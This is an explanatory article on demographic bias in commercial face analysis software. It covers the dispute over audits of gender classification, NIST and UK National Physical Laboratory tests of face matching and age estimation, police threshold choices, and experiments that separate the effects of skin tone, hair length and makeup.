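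Wood complained mainly that the paper claimed to expose flaws in "facial recognition products" but tested only gender classification. He wrote that Rekognition's gender labels and its face matching use different technology and training data, and that customers mostly use the labels to search photo collections. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes the same criticism of nearly all the press coverage.

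Wood and ITIF are right that the audit provides no evidence on how well Rekognition matches faces. But their objection does not affect the audit's finding, which was about the gender labels Amazon sold. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's reply, including her point that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. If officers looking for a woman searched only the photographs labelled "female", they would miss her if the system had labelled her "male", however well it matched faces. Buolamwini did not show that a police force had done this with Rekognition.

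Wood also objected that the paper did not state which confidence threshold the researchers had used, and wrote that results were "much different" at the recommended threshold. The IBM case shows that a threshold can make a large difference. However, Amazon recommended the 99% threshold for police use of face matching. Wood gave no recommended threshold for gender labels and reported no error rates for gender classification at any stated threshold. Judging Rekognition with a threshold would require both the error rate and the share of each group left without a label.

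Buolamwini replied that a high score can mean that a system is confidently wrong, and that many customers keep the default settings. The second point had some support from an Amazon customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, whose spokesperson told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it used Rekognition only to generate leads and that officers made the decisions. Its statement concerned face matching, so it is not evidence of how customers handled gender labels, but it shows that police could use the product without following a recommendation in Amazon's documentation.

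Amazon's strongest objection was that it had replaced the tested version of its software before the paper appeared. The auditors ran their test in August 2018, Amazon made what Wood called a significant set of improvements in November, and the paper came out in January 2019. Its figures were still accurate for the version on sale in August. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version, but AWS did not give a number.

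As evidence that the new version worked, Wood described an internal test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Amazon found no significant difference in gender-classification accuracy across the groups. An error rate of 31% for African American women would have meant about 310 errors among the 1,000 tested, too many to overlook. So either the November version was much better, or the pictures were much easier to classify than the portraits, or Amazon left out doubtful cases as IBM had. Wood did not publish the images, the error rates or the threshold, and Buolamwini pointed out that outsiders could not check the make-up of the test set. Similar accuracy across ethnic groups also would not rule out a gender gap of the same size in each group.

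In Amazon's other test, which concerned matching, staff compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. However, a strict threshold reduces false matches partly by making the system return fewer matches of any kind. Wood did not report how often Rekognition failed to recognise someone who was in the database, or break the results down by gender or skin type.

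An independent test could have resolved much of this. NIST's tests required companies to hand over software that the agency could run itself, but Wood said Rekognition was too large and too dependent on Amazon's servers to be downloaded. He offered to work with NIST on a different kind of test.

The dispute soon moved from accuracy to policing. In the spring of 2019, about 45 researchers, some of them at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, asked Amazon in an open letter to stop selling Rekognition to police, as reported in Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. Amazon continued the sales for another year. In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States, it paused police use of its face-matching service for at least a year, and in 2021 it extended the pause until further notice. The pause did not apply to gender labels. Also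 in June 2020, IBM left the facial-recognition market, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police until Congress regulated it.

### What the improvement shows about training data

The first audit left open whether the cameras had recorded too little detail in darker faces, but the quick improvement settles the question. In 2018 Microsoft's service correctly labelled all but 4 of the darker women from the same portraits, so the pictures must have contained enough information, which the 2017 software had failed to use.

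It is much less clear whether more varied training data made the difference. Raji and Buolamwini describe the updates as apparently "data-driven", because IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all stressed data in their statements, but they acknowledge that the effects of new algorithms and training methods remain unknown. IBM replaced both its network and its training images, and Microsoft changed both its classifier and its data. To separate the effects, the companies would have had to train the old network on the new images and the new network on the old images, but they published no such comparison.

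For Face++, a lower threshold for the label "female" could explain the change without any new data. The number of women it mislabelled fell from about 121 to 14, while the number of mislabelled men rose from about 5 to 6. For the threshold to explain the whole change, the 2017 classifier must already have scored nearly all the women higher than nearly all the men, but with the threshold set too high. The two sets of error rates are compatible with this explanation, but it is not especially likely.

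Microsoft's and IBM's errors fell steeply among both darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men. A new threshold cannot explain this, so their classifiers must have become better at distinguishing them, whether because of the data, the network or both.

IBM's result also suggests that balanced training data may not be enough to make a classifier equally accurate for every group. Puri described the new training set as balanced, but the classifier still got 17.0% of darker women wrong, compared with 2.4% of lighter women and 0.6% of darker men. His description was vague, however, so the set may not have contained equal numbers from each group.

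The companies also knew what the test would contain. Raji and Buolamwini had not given them the benchmark, but the first paper named the six parliaments, whose portraits were online, so anybody could rebuild it, as IBM did. Even without training on those portraits, a developer could gain an unfair advantage by trying several versions of a classifier and releasing the one that did best on African and Nordic politicians. Some of the improvement might then disappear on other people. Raji and Buolamwini raise this possibility and recommend a second balanced test set.

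### Did the gains reach other pictures and tasks?

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) set out five ethical concerns about auditing commercial face software and warned that a well-meant audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Raji and Buolamwini have also acknowledged that the scope of an audit can be a problem. An audit that covers one task, four groups and a few named companies gives those companies a reason to fix only that task for those groups. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos show that improvements at three companies did not bring the rest of the market up to the same level. An update to a gender classifier also need not change the same company's age estimates or face matching, particularly if the company builds them separately, as Wood wrote of Rekognition.

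Later tests of gender classification on other pictures suggest that the gains carried over only in part. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) reports an audit of five systems, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, on photographs of cricketers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate on the unaltered photographs, classifying 98.22% correctly. Among players from the Global North, however, the disparity between men and women ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++. On the parliamentary portraits in August 2018, the gender gap had been under one percentage point for Microsoft and 1.6 points for Face++. The comparison shows that a small gap on official portraits does not guarantee a small gap on other pictures. It cannot prove that anyone had tuned a product to the benchmark, because the two audits used different populations and different kinds of pictures,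 and the companies may have changed their software in between.

Amazon's Rekognition also seems to have improved, though with weaknesses that the audits did not examine. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested how perceived attractiveness affects gender labels. Rekognition correctly labelled every woman in the "attractive" category and 88.96% of those in the "unattractive" one. Black people were at less of a disadvantage with Rekognition, but accuracy fell more sharply for Asian women in the "unattractive" category. The parliamentary benchmark could not have revealed this, because it included no Asian parliaments and no ratings of attractiveness.

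Nobody appears to have repeated the parliamentary test on these services in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), compares five commercial services, including Amazon's and Face++'s, on face matching rather than gender classification. It found Face++ much less accurate than Amazon on photographs of both celebrities and athletes. A full repeat is no longer possible because IBM has shut down its service and Microsoft has stopped offering gender labels.

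Without newer figures, researchers still cite the old ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (February 2026) cites the 2018 re-audit as evidence that the companies reduced their error gaps. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) uses the 34.7% error rate to show that commercial services "perform poorly" on women, although IBM's error rate on the same portraits had fallen to half that by August 2018. It also wrongly lists Amazon and Clarifai among the services tested in the first audit.

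## Government tests of face matching and age estimation

Government laboratories have tested face matching, which the audits of gender labels left out. NIST published its main study of differences between groups in December 2019. Six years later the British government published a smaller study, in which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the software that police use to search their national database. Both studies found more false matches among women than among men.

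### How NIST tests an algorithm

NIST staff run each developer's finished program on photographs from government files, and accept a new submission from each developer every four months. Since October 2026, newcomers to the database-search test have first had to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison, as Singal reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

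In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at border crossings. Most of the algorithms were commercial prototypes that did not necessarily match a product on sale. NIST did not retrain any of the algorithms.

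The records listed each person's sex and age. Only the mugshot records also listed race, so for the other sets the testers used country of birth as a rough substitute. They limited that comparison to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the algorithm wrongly accepts as the same person. It depends heavily on how the tester pairs them. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as random pairing. To compare groups, NIST therefore pairs people of the same sex and a similar age from the same region.

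### More false matches among women

With most algorithms and datasets, women's false match rate was two to five times men's. The ratio varied with the algorithm and the person's country of birth and age.

Differences by region of birth were larger, often tenfold and sometimes more than a hundredfold. In the application photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates, and people from Eastern Europe the lowest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, followed by African Americans and Asians in an order that depended on sex and algorithm. Children and the elderly also had higher rates.

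NIST tested database searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher false positive rates for African American women, according to its announcement of the study. Gender classifiers also mislabelled this group most often, but a false match is potentially more serious because it can make someone a suspect.

False non-match rates differed much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three. These errors were often more common among women, especially in mugshots, but there were so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues declined to state a general rule. The errors were too rare in good application photographs to compare reliably. The 2002 and 2012 finding that software recognises women less often than men therefore holds only for some modern algorithms and pictures.

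Photography seems to explain much of the remaining difference in false non-match rates. Black people had the lowest rates of any group in the mugshots, which police take with a set-up meant to work for all races. In the border pictures, which are taken more hastily, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues caution that the mugshot result might instead reflect the time between arrests, since ageing makes people harder to recognise. False match rates, by contrast, differed between groups even in excellent photographs.

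The share of people an algorithm failed to recognise ranged from under 0.5% to over 10%. In database searches, a few algorithms, from NEC, the French company Idemia and others, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A customer normally uses one algorithm, and an average would not describe its performance.

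### One threshold for everyone

Matching systems usually apply one threshold to everybody because they cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. This can turn a slight difference in similarity scores into a large difference in error rates. Suppose the scores for pairs of photos of two different men follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold so that 3 in 100,000 of these pairs pass as matches. The threshold is then about four standard deviations above the average score. If pairs of photos of two different women score just 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, about 15 in 100,000 pass, five times as many. A shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce a ratio of about a hundred.

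If two pictures of the same woman also score higher, the system will fail to recognise women less often than it fails to recognise men. One group can therefore have more false matches and fewer false non-matches than another at the same threshold. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that compare false non-match rates after fixing the false match rate separately for each group. This in effect gives each group its own threshold, which hides the differences customers would experience.

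In a database search, even a very low false match rate adds up:

expected false candidates = number of people in the database × false match rate

NIST now compares groups at thresholds that give each algorithm an overall false match rate of 0.00003. At that rate, a search of a million faces produces about 30 false candidates. For a group with ten times that rate, it produces about 300. If 0.00003 were the rate for men, the 2019 ratios would imply 60 to 150 for women.

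These numbers apply when the program compares the photograph with each face separately, which not all programs do, and when everyone in the database is the same sex and from the same age group and region as the person in the photograph. A mixed database would produce fewer false candidates, because software seldom matches a young woman with an old man. But the ratio between groups matters even in a small database. With 10,000 comparable faces, the chance of at least one false candidate is 26% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one.

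Operators can respond by raising the threshold, but the system then misses more of the people it should find. Police can also search without a threshold, in which case the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, whether or not the person is in the database. Group differences in the false positive rate no longer matter, since every search for an absent person returns only wrong faces. The outcome depends on the officers who review the candidates, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely in their ability to compare faces and that some do it badly.

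### NIST's newer measurements

NIST published a report in 2022, NISTIR 8429, on ways of summarising differences between groups. It now applies such measures to every algorithm in its one-to-one test and publishes the results on its *FRTE Demographics* page. One column compares women with men. NIST divides women's false match rate by men's for each of 25 combinations of region and age group. It then takes the geometric mean of the 25 ratios, so 1 means no difference on average. An algorithm could still score 1 if its false match rate for women was twice the rate for men in some combinations and half the rate for men in others.

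Another measure divides the highest rate of any group by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups had false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 8 in 100,000, the highest would be about 4.8 times the geometric mean. If an update then raised the third group's rate to 8, the measure would fall to about 2.8, which would look like an improvement even though the software had become worse for one group and better for none. The testing company Fime and its academic partners concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias, according to Sanon (2026) in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*.

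NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, gives examples of false positive rates among women in database searches. In one example, East Asian women had about 200 times the rate of East European women, and West African women about 19 times. In another, the rate was no more than three times that of East European women.

These ratios partly reflect who was in the database, since a false match is more likely when the database holds more people from one's own group. NIST's database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If the software mostly confuses women with others from the same region, dividing by each group's size relative to the East European group reduces the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African one from 19 to about 50. The disadvantage of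 West African women was therefore probably much closer to that of East Asian women than it appears from the raw ratios.

In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that the newest one-to-one results, from September 2026, brought changes among the leading developers, but that differences between demographic groups persisted.

### Training data or similar faces?

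NIST's study did not test causes. The agency had no control over how developers trained their algorithms, and it did not try to relate errors to skin tone or other features. But one finding bears on training data. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on White faces, while most other algorithms had high rates on East Asian faces.

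All the algorithms processed the same photographs, so neither poor pictures nor a greater similarity among East Asian faces can explain why those faces caused many false matches with some algorithms and few with others. Something the developers did must have mattered. The obvious explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces, and Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, called the results "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes". But NIST did not know what training data the developers had used. Developers in China may also have chosen among versions of their software by testing them on East Asian faces, which would favour those faces even if the training data were the same.

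The finding also concerns ancestry, not sex. NIST identified no comparable set of developers whose algorithms reversed the gender gap, and the 2019 study found higher false match rates for women consistently across algorithms and datasets. Almost every developer may have trained on too few women, or women's faces, at least in photographs, may be harder for this kind of software to tell apart. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, and researchers have since tried to do so by training matching networks on data with different proportions of women.

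On its current web page, NIST attributes false matches primarily to "anatomic similarity of the faces", but adds that scores can be higher for a group that is under-represented in the training data. These explanations are compatible, because a network trained on few women may never learn the details that distinguish one woman from another.

An algorithm can also reduce the gap without new training data. When software searches a database for a match to a photograph, it can compare each score with the scores for many other faces. If the photograph scores unusually high against hundreds of people, for example, the program can discount them all. Grother and colleagues mention that the database can be used to reduce group differences, and Idemia has published an account of how it achieved equal false positive rates. A small gap in a finished product therefore does not prove that its training data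 was balanced.

### The search software of the British police

British police search for suspects among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 face searches a month, typically with a still from a security camera or phone. The software came from Cognitec, whose gender classifier did badly on older women in NIST's 2015 test.

For NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,914 of the searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate with a score above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the percentage of these searches that returned at least one false positive. The last row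 instead gives the percentage of searches that found a person who was in the database.

| Group | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
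| Everyone | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| Correct person found | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Black women accounted for most of this gap. They made up 60 of the 203 women but roughly three quarters of the women's false positives. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. The database contained equal numbers of people from each group, so Black women's higher false positive rate cannot be the result of having more Black women to confuse them with.

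News reports have said that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for White women represents about one search with a false positive. The rate for Black women comes from only 60 people and could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Even the low end of that range is far above the rate for White women or Black men.

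Part of the pattern is consistent with using a single threshold for all groups. At the strictest setting, 0.9, the software produced no false positives and found 90.1% of the Black women in the database but only 83.0% of the Black men. Black women seem to have had generally higher scores than Black men, with more false positives and fewer misses. Compared with White women, however, they had many more false positives and no fewer misses. A separate, higher threshold for Black women could therefore have reduced their false positives, but the software would have missed more of them.

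A false positive puts at risk somebody in the database who looks like the person in the security footage and usually belongs to the same group. NPL estimated who would be wrongly returned if the mix of people in the searches matched arrest figures. Black women were about 1% of those arrested but would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men, 69% of those arrested, would be 29%. Even so, in some of NPL's comparisons, changing the mix of people in the searches altered the list of candidates more than the software's bias did.

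The real database is about a hundred times as large as the test one and has a different make-up. Even if only 1% of its photographs were of Black women, that would be about 190,000, six times as many as in the test. A search with the same software and threshold could therefore produce more false positives than NPL measured. Blurred stills from security cameras would also give different results from NPL's mostly good pictures.

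### Police objections to a higher threshold

The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold police used, but it does not give that threshold. In NPL's results, the software found the right person in only 97.4% of searches at a threshold of 0.85, so police probably used 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The summary describes these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

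Police chiefs had learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. The council reversed the decision the following month.

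That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because many of the missing candidates must have been the wrong people, and the documents do not separate them from the right ones. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 eliminated over 90% of false positives and lowered the rate of correct identifications by 1.6 percentage points. The drop may be much larger with poor pictures, because two images of the same person then tend to get lower scores.

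The Home Office responded to the test by buying a new algorithm from Idemia and asking the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches. Police reissued their guidance, which requires a trained operator and an investigator to look at every possible match and treats a match as a lead, not evidence. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, though nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that neither the Home Office nor the police had told it about the bias.

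The inspectors' report, published in November 2026, casts doubt on the manual checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a few cases officers relied too heavily on one. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week earlier, the government had announced an independent watchdog and new laws on police use of the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

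### Do the best algorithms treat everyone alike?

Companies and the trade press often argue that bias is a problem of old or poor software. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, covered an earlier NPL test of an NEC system, published in 2023, and wrote that bias "was eliminated from the system" at the settings London's Metropolitan Police used. Cognitec similarly told Biometric Update, for *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that the police were using an outdated version of its software and that upgrades had since "significantly minimized bias".

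The evidence supports a weaker version of this argument. Biometric Update reports in *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* that a significant imbalance affecting Black people appeared in the 2023 test when NPL lowered NEC's threshold. The claim that bias had disappeared was true for one range of settings, but customers can choose others. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Without a threshold, the Cognitec software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of NPL's searches for people in the database, yet it had some of the largest group differences in false positives once NPL applied a threshold that police might use.

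NPL's evaluation of Idemia's algorithm is a better test because it used the same volunteers. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every photograph of a person in the database scored at least 3,981, and no false candidate scored above 3,051. Any threshold between the two gave perfect results for every group.

False positives from Idemia's new algorithm were also spread more evenly across groups. At a threshold where 2.0% of all searches produced a false positive, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women, a ratio of about 3.5. At a similar overall rate of 2.7%, Cognitec's software had rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. The Idemia differences were not statistically significant at that threshold, but with only 60 Black women in the test, NPL could easily have missed a real difference of this size. At a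 very strict threshold, the errors were missed matches instead. Idemia's algorithm found 96.4% of men, 93.6% of women and 90.2% of Black women. The gaps between men and women, and between Black men and Black women, were both statistically significant.

The perfect score would not necessarily hold for the police database. If none of 3,914 searches returns a false positive, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%. If false positives rise in proportion to the size of the database, searching a hundred times as many faces could raise that to about 8%. The increase may be much smaller with Idemia's software, since NIST found in 2019 that some algorithms with equal false positive rates across groups also kept those rates stable as the database grew. Only tests with operational pictures and a database of realistic size can show what the rate would be in police use.

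### Age estimation

NIST restarted its tests of age estimation in 2024, after a ten-year gap. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) update their report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, as companies submit new software, and by August 2025 it included detailed results for 33 algorithms from 20 developers. The basic measure is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. In the first round, errors were generally larger for women than for men. As with face matching, the test cannot show whether a shortage of women in the training data caused the difference. Makeup is another possible cause, since it can change how old a face looks.

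The errors matter more now that websites use such software to decide who may enter. Britain has required pornography sites to check their users' ages since July 2025, and Australia barred under-16s from the largest social networks that December. Because estimates are inexact, a site with a minimum age of 18 may require an estimate above 25 and ask everyone else for identification. NIST counts a false positive when a person aged 14 to 17 passes such a check.

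A small difference in average error can have a large effect on an age check. Suppose that a check asks anyone who appears younger than 25 for identification, and that its estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of 3 years for males and 3.5 years for females. A 17-year-old would pass without identification only if the estimate were at least 8 years too high, which would happen to 1.7% of boys and 3.4% of girls. The check would also wrongly place 9% of 30-year-old men and 13% of 30-year-old women below 25 and ask them for identification.

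The direction of the errors also matters, so NIST also reports the average signed error for each demographic group. If the software overestimated girls' ages by an average of two years, with the same spread as for boys, 5.5% of 17-year-old girls would pass. Adult women would then pass more easily than men, so a company that looked only at complaints from adults would see no disadvantage for women.

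Singal (2026) explains in *NIST age estimation results* that the ranking of algorithms in September 2026 depended on which ages, demographic groups, image resolution and thresholds a customer cares about. Vendors can pick the comparison that suits them. After an update in January 2026, the chief executive of Yoti, a British age-check company, drew attention to results on 917,582 mugshots of White people aged 18 to 30, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. He argued that mugshots of that resolution best approximate phone selfies. A website can't use a result for young White adults to judge how well an algorithm estimates the ages of 17-year-old Black or Asian girls.

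## Experiments that separate skin tone, hair and makeup

The audits could not separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of hairstyle, makeup, age and face shape. For example, in portraits from the six parliaments used in the 2018 audit, IBM researchers found short hair on 72% of the darker women and 46% of the lighter women. A classifier that did not use skin tone but labeled 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women "male" would misclassify 15.0% of the darker women and 10.3% of the lighter women.

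The benchmark has too few people for an auditor to compare only women who are alike in everything except skin tone. Sorting its 1,270 members by gender, skin tone, hair length, makeup and three age bands gives 48 groups with an average of 26 people each. Some groups would be almost empty because hardly any of the men had long hair. Sorting also can't control for differences that nobody recorded.

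An experiment can isolate the effect of one attribute of a face by changing it while keeping the rest the same. Researchers at IBM and Amazon did this for gender classification. Audits had criticised both companies' products, so both had an interest in showing that skin tone was not to blame. But the researchers published their methods, and Buolamwini commented on the IBM paper. She and Gebru had earlier suggested that darker skin might not be the whole explanation.

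### Lightening and darkening real portraits

For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM Research tested the August 2018 version of IBM's Watson service. They used their own collection of 1,204 portraits, including 212 of darker-skinned women and about 296 of lighter-skinned women. Watson correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of darker women, 98.5% of lighter women, 99.3% of darker men and 99.5% of lighter men. Its 17.5% error rate for darker women is close to the 17.0% that outside auditors measured in the same month.

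A computer can store each pixel as one number for brightness and two for colour. The IBM team found that nearly all the variation in skin tone from person to person was in brightness, so they could lighten or darken a face by changing brightness alone.

The team changed skin brightness in two ways. The quick method adds the same amount to every brightness value, so that the most common value among the skin pixels reaches a chosen level. It takes milliseconds, but the results often look unnatural. The slow method, called optimal transport, matches the distribution of skin brightness to that of a target portrait of another person, while changing the picture as little as possible. The faces look more realistic, but each takes up to a minute, so the team used only ten target portraits.

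Watson returned a score between 0 and 1, and labelled a face "male" if the score was above 0.5. For each darker woman, the team averaged the scores of her lightened versions. Lightening changed the label from "male" to "female" for 5 of the 212 women with the quick method and 9 with the slow one. Darkening the lighter women changed the label to "male" for none of them with the quick method and 2 with the slow one. Most scores changed by less than 0.1.

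Muthukumar and colleagues slightly overstated their result when they concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. Watson initially misclassified about 37 darker women, so the 9 whom it classified correctly after lightening were roughly a quarter of the errors. The paper does not report how many women went from correctly classified to misclassified. If none did, the error rate would fall from 17.5% to about 13%. The slow method also shifted darker women's average score by a small but statistically significant amount. But about three quarters of the misclassified women stayed misclassified, and scores hardly changed for those Watson had labelled "male" with a score above 0.9.

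### Hair length in the same portraits

The team noticed that most of the darker-skinned women Watson misclassified had short hair. They then labelled every woman's hair by hand as short or long. The table shows the percentage of women Watson classified correctly.

| Hair | Darker women | Lighter women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75 | 90 |
| Long | 92 | 99.5 |

Short hair went with more errors in both groups, and more of the darker women had it. To estimate how much of the gap this explains, one can calculate what Watson's accuracy on darker women would be if 46% of them had short hair, as among lighter women, instead of 72%:

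darker women, actual mix: 0.72 × 75 + 0.28 × 92 = 79.8%

darker women, lighter women's mix: 0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92 = 84.2%

lighter women, actual mix: 0.46 × 90 + 0.54 × 99.5 = 95.1%

After accounting for hair length, the gap in Watson's performance between darker and lighter women shrinks from about 15 percentage points to about 11, so the difference in hair length accounts for a little under 30% of it. The rest of the gap exists because Watson did worse on darker women than on lighter women with hair of the same length.

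These subgroup figures differ slightly from the paper's totals, which are 82.5% for darker women and 98.5% for lighter women. The paper also mentions 33 misclassified darker women, 29 of them with short hair, which would make the accuracy 84.4%. With those counts, the change in hair length would remove 3.2 percentage points of error instead of 4.4, but most of the gap remains in both cases.

A finer measure of hair length might explain more. "Short" can mean a bob or a closely shaved head, and if more of the darker-skinned women had very short hair, the two short-haired groups still differed in hair length. The Amazon team, which built its own copy of the benchmark, reported that almost none of the lighter-skinned women had short hair, whereas IBM had counted nearly half. The two teams must have defined "short" very differently.

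### Faces without hair, and the part played by makeup

To test whether the gap would remain without hair, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the portraits to remove all hair. They couldn't get Watson's finished gender classifier to work on these crops, so they trained simple classifiers on the lists of numbers that two existing networks produced for each cropped face. They used 20,000 celebrity photographs for the training.

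The new classifier correctly classified 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women when it used features from an IBM network. With features from a more modern research network, it correctly classified 82.5% and 97.6%, or 75.4% and 95.5% with a different setting. The gap between the two groups was at least 14 percentage points in all three tests, which used images without hair.

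The team next looked for the parts of a face that a classifier relies on. They trained another network on 162,768 photographs from CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs. For each photograph, a program searched for the smallest set of image details that would produce the same label by itself. For women, these details were mostly in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips appeared pink or red. For men, they were in the nose and forehead.

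The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat lip and eye makeup as a sign that a face was a woman's, because celebrities wear more of it than most people. They add that lips and cheekbones differ on average between women of European and African descent, so a network trained mainly on one group may do worse on the other. Both suggestions are plausible, but the team did not add or remove makeup on any face. The network was also simple and classified only 70.5% of darker-skinned women correctly, so Watson may have relied on different features.

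### Matched synthetic faces

Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon, Caltech and MIT wanted to change hair as well as skin, which is hard to do convincingly in a real photograph. For *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, they used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. Small changes to the numbers produce a slightly different face.

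The team first had to find which changes to the numbers would lengthen hair or darken skin. They generated 5,000 faces and paid people to rate each one for perceived gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smile. They then used a statistical model to find a direction for each attribute, meaning a combination of changes to the numbers that mainly alters that attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the team adjusted the directions to cancel such side effects.

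The team then created 1,000 families of eight faces. Each family contains every combination of male or female, lighter or darker skin, and shorter or longer hair, with the face otherwise as similar as possible. People rated all the pictures too, and the team used the gender they perceived, rather than the one it had intended, as the correct label. After removing children and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, the team had 5,335 pictures. The ratings for the whole project cost about $6,000, far less than photographing thousands of people.

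The team tested two research classifiers it had trained itself, not Amazon's own product. One was trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a set designed to be more balanced by race. On real parliamentary portraits, both made the most errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the synthetic faces, they again made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with shorter hair, but changing skin tone had no consistent effect. In a regression that included all the rated attributes, skin tone also had a negligible effect on errors, while facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects.

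Both classifiers did best on young and middle-aged adults. The one trained on CelebA often labelled small boys and babies "female". Hair length made little difference for men, but this may be because StyleGAN2 often added a beard when the team lengthened a man's hair, and the beard could have helped the classifier label him male.

The beards show how much the experiment depends on the generator. StyleGAN2 was trained on Flickr photographs, mostly of White people, and without guidance it mostly produced White-looking faces. The team used the human ratings to steer it towards darker skin, but a generator cannot reliably draw hairstyles or features that were rare in its training photographs. Some of its darker-skinned women may look like European women with darker skin. Such faces are suitable for testing skin tone alone, but they may lack whatever makes real African women politicians hard to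 classify. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. The earrings might have made darker-skinned women easier to classify, but the team noticed them too late to have them rated.

### Why a gap can remain without hair

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that hair length affects the labels women receive, whereas the IBM team concluded from its cropped faces that hair was unimportant. These findings can be reconciled because a classifier combines many cues, and one can make up for another. When hair is visible, long hair may lead the classifier to label a woman correctly even if her face alone would give an uncertain result. Short hair removes that help or counts against her. When no hair is visible, the classifier has to rely on the face, and it can still be less accurate on faces unlike those in its training data.

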